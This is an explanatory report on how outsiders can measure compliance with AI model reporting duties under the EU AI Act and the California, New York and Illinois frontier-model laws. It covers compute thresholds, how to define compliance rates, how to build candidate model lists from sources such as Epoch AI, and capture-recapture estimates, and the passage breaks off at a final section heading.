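# Measuring compliance with AI model reporting rules when nobody has a list of the models covered

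## What the reporting rules require, and why there is no list of covered models

AI model reporting rules are laws that require developers to notify a regulator about certain AI models or publish documents about them. Many of these duties apply only above a threshold, usually set by training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union imposes extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

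The compliance rate for a reporting rule is the number of covered models that have the required report, divided by the total number of covered models. A model is covered if a given duty legally applies to it on a given date. Anyone with patience can count published reports, but usually nobody has a complete list of the covered population, meaning all the covered models. Suppose an outsider finds 18 reports, all of them for covered models. The reports don't show how many models the law covers, so the outsider can't tell whether compliance is 90% (18 of 20 models) or 45% (18 of 40).

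A missing report might mean that the developer broke the law, or that the law never applied to that model. When outsiders cannot tell which, this uncertainty is called null compliance, and much of the work of measuring compliance consists of reducing it.

### The rules as they stand in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers every provider (the company or body legally responsible for a model) of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a versatile model that other companies can build into their own products. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that these providers must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties under *Article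 53* unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The lower tier has no hard compute threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs there if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a rule restated in the same guidelines (European Commission, 2025). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission may also designate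 a model itself, including one it discovers without being notified.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties on general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028. The consolidated text of Article 52 as of 27 July 2026 shows no Omnibus change, and the Commission's August 2026 description of the general duties matches the list in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

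The American threshold of 10^26 operations is older than the state laws that now use it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty.

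California then used the same compute threshold in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report for each released model, while large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

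New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy these definitions almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. The two later laws also require large developers to file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, which matters a good deal for measurement.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Recipient | Public? | Applies from |
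|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 53 | General-purpose model on the EU market | Summary of training content | Public | Yes | 2 Aug 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Art. 53 | Same, minus most open-source models | Technical documentation | Authorities on request; a separate version for companies building on the model | No | 2 Aug 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 51–52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks | European Commission | No, though the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models | 2 Aug 2025 |
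| California SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 | Transparency report | Public | Yes | 1 Jan 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier AI framework | Public | Yes | 1 Jan 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No | 1 Jan 2026 |
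| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The same three duties | Public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | 1 Jan 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | The same office | List of filers | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly | State emergency management agency | List of filers | 1 Jan 2027 |
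| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Frontier AI framework and yearly independent audit | Public | Yes, with redactions | 1 Jan 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Transparency report | Public | Yes | 2027 or 2028 (lawyers differ) |

The table leaves out reports of safety incidents, which all three states require, because measuring compliance for those would require a count of incidents rather than models. Illinois also has its own version of the internal-use summaries.

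### Notification and publication

The laws require developers to send some information to a regulator and to publish other information, sometimes for the same model. Regulators often don't release the notifications they receive, so an outsider may be able to measure compliance only with the publication requirements.

California's SB 53 imposes both public and confidential reporting duties. Developers must publish a transparency report on their website before or at deployment, so outsiders can look for it on launch day. Developers send summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential channel, and SB 53 exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. Even with a perfect list of developers, outsiders couldn't compute a compliance rate for the confidential duty, because they can't see how many developers submitted summaries.

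Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not make the notification itself public, but its sixth paragraph requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. This is the closest thing in any of the four laws to an official list of covered models. A web search and a news search in October 2026 found no such list, but that does not prove that the Commission has not published one.

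The list would be of limited help. The Commission learns of models through notifications and its own discoveries, so the list would omit any model that its provider did not report and the Commission did not find. It may also omit some models the Commission knows about, because the duty to publish is subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. The list would not cover the lower tier, for which Article 53 creates no register.

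The lists in New York and Illinois will have the same weakness, and it will be easier to see. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show how many developers met the duty to file, but not how many were subject to it. The Act requires a statement to identify names, addresses, owners and contact people. It does not require models or compute to be identified, although the office may ask for more.

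The filings should still help outsiders check compliance with related duties. A company that files in New York has in effect conceded that it also meets California's definition of a large frontier developer, since the wording is the same, and an outsider could then check whether it has published a framework. The filings therefore give a minimum number of covered developers, but not a maximum.

### Why the covered population is unknown

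Under all four laws, the developer is the first to decide whether the law applies to it. It adds up its own compute, checks its own revenue where that matters, and files or doesn't. None of the laws requires a nil return, which is a statement that one has nothing to report, so a regulator can't tell from the filings whether a developer is at 9 × 10^25 operations or is at 2 × 10^26 and has decided not to file. New York can levy $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, but only after notice and a hearing, so the office must first work out who should have filed. Similarly, the Commission can designate a model that nobody notified only if it becomes aware of the model.

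Enforcement has not yet produced a list either. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had also stayed out of informal compliance talks, so the count excludes any non-publishers already in talks. The number of companies that owed a summary is also unknown.

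An outsider who wants to check a developer's decision needs to know the training compute, but developers seldom disclose it and the reporting rules do little to change that. SB 53 requires every transparency report to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but not its training compute. A reader may therefore be unable to tell from a compliant report whether the law required it, and some of the reports an outsider counts may be voluntary ones about models below the threshold. In Europe, developers must put the compute figure in technical documentation that the public does not see.

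The definition makes outside checking harder still, because the three states count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run. A model can therefore start below the 10^26 threshold and cross it months later without a new name or an announcement, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. Revenue is similarly hard to check for private companies. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer's status can also change on 1 January while its models stay the same.

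California's legislators evidently saw the problem with the present definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

Some models never become public. A company may train a model for its own engineers, or abandon it, or use it only to help train a successor. How much this matters depends on the duty. California's transparency report is due on deployment, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. An outsider measuring compliance with that requirement can therefore ignore purely internal models. But the requirement still covers a model supplied quietly to one business customer, which the outsider may never hear of.

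The gap is wider for the duties that attach to developers. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run in which it *intends* to use more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders cannot observe that intention. The EU's two-week period can also start before a model is finished, when the provider learns that the model will meet the condition. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Only the provider has the facts needed to tell whether an unreleased model is a prototype or one it must already report.

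Even someone with all the facts would find cases where the law is unclear. In December 2024 the European Commission promised, in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), to clarify further what counts as a general-purpose model. The guidelines followed in July 2025. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* notes that they contain indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or method for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, whether it has systemic risk, or when a modified model becomes a new one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers may also contest the systemic-risk presumption by pointing to what the model can do. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require it to publish the exchange, so a model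 well above 10^25 FLOP might have dropped out of the upper tier without anyone outside the Commission and the provider knowing.

The American laws have fewer vague terms, but one of them directly affects how many reports are due. A "substantially modified" version of a frontier model needs its own transparency report. SB 53 leaves each large developer to describe, in its own framework, how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could release identical updates and owe different numbers of reports.

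Legislators also change the definitions that determine who is covered. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, before it had taken effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue. This narrowed the group that owes the additional duties, though the developers themselves had not changed.

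The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is unclear. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, but the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate date for transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* treats them as starting in 2028 too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, written after the governor signed the bill in July 2026, mentions no separate date, which would mean they start with the rest of the Act in January 2027. Anyone who checks compliance in Illinois in mid-2027 will have to decide whether every newly deployed frontier model in the state needs a report or none does.

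## Defining the rate: which duty, which unit, which date

Anyone measuring compliance in Illinois has to settle the start date before counting missing reports. Under any reporting rule, a compliance rate has a definite meaning only once the measurer has specified the duty, the unit (a company, a model or a version of a model) and the date on which the duty applied. Different choices can produce rates that are tens of percentage points apart from the same set of published documents.

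### Which duty

"Complying with the AI Act" covers many separate duties. Besides the documentation, copyright policy and training summary, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the appointment of an EU representative by providers based outside the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models must also submit notifications and report incidents. Outsiders can check compliance with few of these duties. For example, the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs providers to send notifications and incident reports through EU SEND, a confidential platform.

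A measurer can treat several duties as a bundle and count only the models that meet all of them. The bundle's rate can't be higher than the lowest of the separate rates, and it may be a lot lower. If 80% of models have a training summary and 80% have a copyright policy, the share with both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many models lack both. The measurer therefore has to check each model for both documents. If compliance with even one duty in the bundle is confidential, outsiders can't measure the bundle's rate.

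Even for a single document, compliance can mean that it exists, that it appeared on time, or that its content is adequate. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider should publish the summary no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. Suppose ten models need a summary. If eight have one today, six had one on launch day, and three have one with every mandatory field properly filled in, the compliance rate is 80%, 60% or 30%, depending on the test used.

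Whether a summary exists is probably the right test for a first measurement, because two people checking the same website should get the same answer. But the result should be described as a publication rate, because a summary can exist without satisfying the law. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) treats a low-quality summary as a potential breach of the duty. The notice calls for the summary to appear on the provider's official website and alongside the model on all its public distribution channels, so a measurer also has to decide whether one of these is enough.

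### Which unit

Suppose provider A releases eight covered models and publishes a report for each. Providers B and C release one covered model each and publish nothing. Eight of the ten models have reports, so the model rate is 80%. One of the three providers has reported, so the provider rate is 33%.

The model rate is the probability that a covered model picked at random has a report, which would matter to a publisher looking for its own website in training data. The provider rate is the share of companies with a duty that are meeting it, which matters more to a regulator deciding how many companies to pursue. The model rate depends heavily on whichever company releases the most models. If A released and reported eight more, the model rate would rise to 89% (16 of 18) even though B and C had still reported nothing.

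A provider rate also needs a rule for partial compliance. If A had skipped one of its eight reports, the model rate would be 70%. The provider rate would be 0% if a provider counts as compliant only when it has reported every model, and 33% if one report is enough. The stricter rule is closer to the law, since each model needs its own report. But it is harder on companies that release many models, because they have more chances to miss a report.

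The unit to count often depends on the duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may write one copyright policy and apply it to all its models, so it makes sense to count providers. The training summary is due for every model on the market, so it makes sense to count models for that duty.

#### What counts as one model

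Models are hard to count because two built from the same base may differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead, since applying the same requirements to near-identical models could be redundant, but they leave the practical rules to others.

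The European Commission's guidelines define a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the training on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that belongs to the same lifecycle, even if the model is already on sale. A version that the provider fine-tunes for programming a year after launch is therefore the same model.

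This was a late change. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), earlier working documents counted a model as distinct if its original provider had modified it enough. On Orrick's reading in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text rules that out.

An EU model count should therefore be a count of large pre-training runs, but outsiders mostly see product names. If provider A's eight releases came from only two pre-training runs, A would have two models under the Commission's definition. Two of the four covered models would then have reports, so the rate would fall from 80% to 50% even though nobody had published or withdrawn anything.

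California's unit is different because a substantially modified model needs its own transparency report. A company could owe one summary in the EU and several reports in California for the same series of releases, so a difference between the two compliance rates would be weak evidence of which law developers take more seriously.

#### When someone else modifies the model

When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

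If an original model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. An unrelated company that uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model further becomes a provider, which adds one model and one provider to the covered population. The same training by the original provider would add nothing to either count.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The model in this example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the substitute cutoff would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-sixtieth of the normal cutoff. Two companies could therefore make the same modification, and only the one unable to estimate the original's compute would exceed its cutoff.

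The Commission expected in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test, so a measurer can leave out most fine-tuned models in public repositories as a starting assumption. A modifier that does qualify has to summarize only the data used for the modification, so a short summary may be complete.

#### One document for a whole family

Under the European Commission's explanatory notice, a provider may use one summary for several models or versions if their summaries would otherwise be identical. If the versions differ, each can have a short summary of its additional training data with a link to the original model's summary. The number of documents can therefore be smaller or larger than the number of models, so dividing documents by models could give a rate above 100%.

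The remedy is to list the models each document covers before counting anything. The template helps because it has fields for each version's name and the date it reached the market. However, it also encourages counting by version, while the guidelines define a model by its pre-training run. The template's example name, "Llama 3.1-405B", identifies one size of model within a family.

Some documents will still be ambiguous. Suppose a provider publishes a summary for "the X family" in January without naming versions, then releases another version in March. The notice calls for a clear statement of which models and versions a summary covers, so a strict count would include only those it names. But a provider that further trains its own model normally has up to six months to update the summary, or less if the new data require a materially significant change to it, so the March version might still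 be lawfully missing in April. It seems best to count a version as covered only if the summary names it, and to state how much the rate would change if unnamed versions in the family were counted too.

### Which date

The training summary is due when a provider places the model on the EU market. The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Supply can take the form of a download, a chatbot, or an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use the model). Copying the model onto a single customer's own computers also counts, as does internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The earliest of these dates applies, so if a provider releases a model in a chatbot in March and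 as a download in June, the summary is due in March.

The date is different for notification of systemic-risk models. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run, and an estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period. A model may therefore enter the denominator for notifications while it is still in training, months before it enters the denominator for summaries.

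#### Models marketed before August 2025

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Omnibus did not change this deadline. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written just after the amendments took effect, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* both give the same date.

Some providers may publish summaries for these older models early. Suppose ten models have reached the market since 2 August 2025 and four have summaries. Another ten models are older, and three of those have summaries. Dividing all seven summaries by the ten models that currently require one gives 70%, which is too high because three of the summaries are for models outside the denominator. Dividing seven by all twenty models gives 35%, which is too low because it counts seven older models as failures up to two years before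 their deadline. The correct rate is four of ten, or 40%. The early summaries are worth recording separately, but the older models must be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator.

From 2 August 2027, the older models are counted in the denominator. If nobody had published anything more by then, the rate in this example would drop from 40% to 35% that day. Separate rates for older and newer models would keep readers from mistaking the drop for a change in behaviour.

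It isn't always clear which group a release belongs to. Under the guidelines, the transition covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, so a provider could apparently keep updating a model from July 2025 and owe no summary until August 2027, if it did no new large pre-training run. Clifford Chance thinks the guidelines support this argument but do not fully settle it. It also thinks the duties should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025. A summary for the modified model could then be due two years before one for the original.

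The start of enforcement in August 2026 doesn't change any of these dates. A model that reached the market in November 2025 without a summary should count as non-compliant from that month.

### Exemptions and models not offered in the EU

An exemption removes a model from the denominator only for the duties the exemption covers. This mainly affects open-source models. Unless the model poses systemic risk, its provider is exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative, but must still publish a training summary. The compliance rate for training summaries should therefore include open-source models.

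For the duties that the exemption does cover, the measurer has to read the licence. The European Commission counts a model as open only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. This is narrower than the common usage, in which a model is "open" if people can download its weights, the numerical values it learned in training. A licence limited to research fails the Commission's test, and so does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The provider must also publish information about the model's architecture and usage, and must not charge for the model. Offering the model only on the provider's own website, with advertisements, counts as charging.

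A systemic-risk model can also leave the upper tier if the Commission accepts the provider's argument that the model poses no such risk. The extra duties apply until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument. If that happened in March, the denominator for those duties would include the model in February but not in April.

Finally, the measurer must establish whether anyone offers the model in the EU. A model available only in other countries is not counted, whatever the provider's nationality. But a model can reach the EU market through another company's product. If an American developer supplies a model to another American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. If the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU,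 the app company would be the provider instead. The model counts in both cases, but a different company is responsible for the missing summary, which matters for a provider rate.

### Stating the rate

A complete statement of a rate needs a sentence like this one, with the italicised parts filled in:

> On [date of the check], [number] of the [total number] [providers, models or versions] required by [law] to publish [one named document] had [published it, published it on time, or published it with adequate content]. This count treats versions and shared documents according to [rule] and excludes [units that were exempt, not yet obliged or not offered in the jurisdiction].

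For an invented set of ten models, a statement of the compliance rate might read: "On 1 October 2026, 8 of the 10 general-purpose models that required a public training summary under Article 53 of the EU AI Act had one on their provider's website (80%). The count treats all of a provider's releases from one pre-training run as one model, and excludes models marketed before 2 August 2025 and models not offered in the EU."

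## Building a list of candidate models and estimating what it misses

The denominator in that statement was easy to determine because its ten models were fictional. For a real rate, the measurer first needs a candidate list of models that may be covered. The list should include doubtful cases, because the measurer can later remove a model that turns out to be too small or exempt, but nobody will notice a covered model that was never listed. Providers of obscure models are probably less likely to publish reports, so a list that omits those models will tend to overstate compliance.

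### Where to look

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI has a database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models, called *AI Models*. The database's size makes it the obvious starting point, but Epoch calls it non-exhaustive. Other public sources have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine several.

| Source | Likely to include | Likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's databases | Well-known language and vision models, some with compute estimates | Unannounced models, many smaller or specialised models, some recent releases |
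| Providers' documentation and API catalogues | Current commercial models, with exact version names | Retired models, privately supplied models, providers the measurer has never heard of |
| Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Models with downloadable weights, including those from obscure providers | Models available only through an API or an app |
| Leaderboards | Strong models, including those from unfamiliar developers | Models nobody has tested, and models that perform poorly for their compute |
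| Regulators' publications | Models or developers that a regulator already knows about | Anything unreported and undiscovered |

Providers often remove retired models from their API catalogues, so the measurer should save a dated copy of each catalogue. A model that reached the EU market in November 2025 and left the catalogue in June 2026 still needed a training summary at launch.

Some models are publicly known but appear in no public catalogue. For example, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected and vetted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A search of hosting sites would miss a model like this, even though the EU rules may cover it, so the measurer also needs to read company announcements and news reports.

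Regulators' publications add little to the list of candidates so far. The state lists of large frontier developers don't exist yet, and I haven't found the EU's list of systemic-risk models. The AI Office must have at least a partial list of providers, since it contacted companies about missing training summaries on 29 August 2026. It also sent requests about safety and security that month, and Mondaq notes that the Commission has not publicly identified the recipients.

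### What Epoch's database includes

A model qualifies for Epoch AI's database if it learns from data, has been trained and has reliable documentation. Epoch AI marks a model in the database as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance or a high training cost. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion.

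Epoch AI's notable models are the wrong place to start for the EU's lower tier. A model passes Epoch's cost test if training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, the cutoff would be $5 million. The EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Epoch's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models*, so a model just above the EU's figure could easily fail the cost test.

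Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. A measurer who downloaded only the list of notable models would have started with less than half of the models above that threshold.

Filtering by compute can also remove covered models. Epoch AI's full database has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), so a filter on that column would drop every model whose compute the developer didn't disclose and Epoch didn't estimate. A separate column marks 521 models that were, or may have been, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. This is a better starting point, though some of these models won't be general-purpose. Epoch had earlier counted 81 models that met this threshold and 86 that might have. The increase reflects new releases and perhaps also better searching, so it doesn't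 show exactly how fast the covered population is growing.

Epoch runs an automated search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. Prominent releases usually appear within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models developed since 2018, and probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation. Epoch's database is most likely to lack recent releases, which matter most to someone checking EU training summaries in late 2026.

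### How Epoch searched for models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. Others measuring compliance could copy its search procedure.

Epoch started with the companies known to have enough hardware. It reviewed all recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers already in its database. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

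Epoch used benchmark scores to find text models from less familiar developers. It checked common tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and GPQA, and public leaderboards. The cutoff was the lowest score among three models that Epoch already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Any model that matched or beat this score became a candidate. For Chinese developers, Epoch searched two China-focused leaderboards with a lower cutoff and included every model that scored above those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It then estimated each candidate's compute, but the margin of error is large enough that a single model can easily end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

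This is a sensible way to find developers that nobody was watching. One of the 33 models came from the oil company Aramco, so covered developers may not all be famous AI labs. But the method selects models by performance, while the legal presumption depends on compute. A model whose training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently might score below the cutoff and never become a candidate. The same could happen to a large model that performs well only in languages the benchmarks don't test.

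Image and video models have no standard benchmarks at this scale, so Epoch examined the leading services one by one. It compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. If a video model came out within a year of Movie Gen and performed worse, Epoch assumed it had used less compute. Epoch included OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 because they performed better than Movie Gen, including in user preference tests, and both companies had the necessary hardware. It put two other strong video models, Kling and Seedance, on the list of 22 doubtful cases. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models that it thought were above the threshold.

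The resulting list is useful for finding providers, but it would be a poor denominator for measuring compliance with the EU's training summary rule today. Its newest models date from mid-2025, so most models on it probably don't need a summary until August 2027. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch made its estimate.

### Merging the sources

Suppose list A contains 60 models, list B contains 45, and 36 models appear on both. Together the lists contain 69 distinct models. Matching the entries takes some work because the same model may have a marketing name, an API identifier and a repository name. Hosting sites also contain compressed copies and fine-tuned versions uploaded by other people.

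The measurer should decide what unit to count before matching entries. If the unit is a large pre-training run, as in the EU, the list needs to record the base model each entry came from. Epoch records a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries. A blank might mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that its base model is unknown.

When Epoch forecasts model counts, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. But its list of 33 models has separate entries for GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Epoch thinks was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 was built on GPT-4o itself, the two would count as one model under the EU guidelines.

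Provider names need merging as well. Epoch standardises different spellings of an organisation's name but keeps Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separate. That makes sense for a history of research, but calculating a provider rate requires knowing which legal entity put each model on the market.

If Epoch knows only the year a model was published, it enters 1 July as the date. A model known only to date from 2025 would therefore be dated 1 July 2025, and anyone who took that date at face value would give the model the later deadline for older models. Even a precise date may be the date of a paper or an announcement rather than the date the model reached the EU market. It is safer to treat these dates as provisional for any model near the cutoff.

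The merged list should still show which sources each model came from. The measurer will need this information to estimate how many models are missing from every source.

### Comparing the list with forecasts

A 2025 forecast by Kumar and Manning gives a rough idea of how many large models to expect. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They modelled the distribution of training compute across each year's releases, then counted the releases above the threshold. They say the result is not the number of models in legal scope. Some models will never reach the EU market, for instance, and the EU can move the threshold.

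The latest comparable count is Epoch AI's 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from mid-2025. Epoch's *Data on AI Models* reported that an average of roughly two such models were announced each month during 2024. If that pace continued, there would be about 65 by October 2026 and 117 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Reaching the top of the range would require about 6.5 announcements a month. A merged list with only 40 models above the threshold in October 2026 would therefore look incomplete.

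Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of training runs. It then used historical data to project how many notable models developers would release each year and how their compute would compare with the largest run. The median projection was about 10 models above the threshold by the start of 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80.

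When Epoch tested a simpler version of this method on past data, its two-year predictions of annual model counts were off by an average of 5 models. That is decent for counts in the dozens, but the test used models that Epoch knew about. The forecast extrapolates from Epoch's own database and explicitly excludes models that are never revealed. It can therefore suggest that a list is out of date, but it can't be used to estimate how many models the database has always missed.

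There are three known models above 10^26 FLOP, well short of the projection of about 10 by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and it labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The third is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI still named as the largest known training run in 2026.

One explanation is secrecy. Epoch notes that leading developers have published fewer training details in recent years. Another is that developers are training fewer huge models than Epoch expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments with training methods. If secrecy is the explanation, the covered population is much larger than the known list, but it may not be if developers are training fewer huge models. The public counts don't show which explanation is right,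 so it would be a mistake to use the forecast as the denominator.

### Estimating what both lists miss

Capture-recapture uses the lists themselves to estimate how many models they miss. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 80% of the fish in the lake. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) credits ChandraSekar and Deming with first applying the method to human populations, in 1949.

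For AI models, appearing on a list takes the place of being caught. Lists A and B from the earlier example give these counts:

| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| **On list A** | 36 | 24 |
| **Not on list A** | 9 | Unknown |

List B has 45 models, and 36 of them (80%) are also on list A. If list B is a fair sample, list A should contain about 80% of all the models. List A has 60 models, so the total would be 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The lists already contain 69 distinct models, which leaves 6 unseen. The standard formula gives the unseen number directly:

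> Unseen models = (models only on A × models only on B) ÷ models on both = (24 × 9) ÷ 36 = 6

This estimate depends on several assumptions, which *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out for pairs of lists. One is that the population does not change between the two lists. If list A dates from June and list B from October, models released in between can only be on list B, and the formula will treat their absence from list A as poor coverage. Using the same release-date cutoff for both lists avoids this.

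The matching must also be perfect. Suppose the measurer fails to recognise 4 of the 36 shared models because they have different names on each list. The apparent overlap falls to 32, and the estimated total rises from 75 to about 84. Mistaking different models for the same one increases the apparent overlap and lowers the estimate. Both lists should also contain only models that meet the same legal test, or the result will not be an estimate of the covered population.

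The most troublesome assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a model's presence on list A doesn't change its chance of being on list B. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio. Among models on list A, the odds of being on list B are 36 to 24, or 1.5. If there are 6 unseen models, the odds among models not on list A are 9 to 6, also 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1 and the lists are independent.

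If the odds ratio is 5, the odds of being on list B are five times as high for models on list A as for other models. The number of unseen models is then also five times as high, about 30 instead of 6, and the total is 99 instead of 75.

The 69 observed models are the same in both cases. The odds ratio depends on the number of unseen models, which is what the measurer is trying to estimate. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for these estimates, therefore treats independence as something the measurer must assume when there are two lists and no other information about their contents.

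### Why the method undercounts AI models

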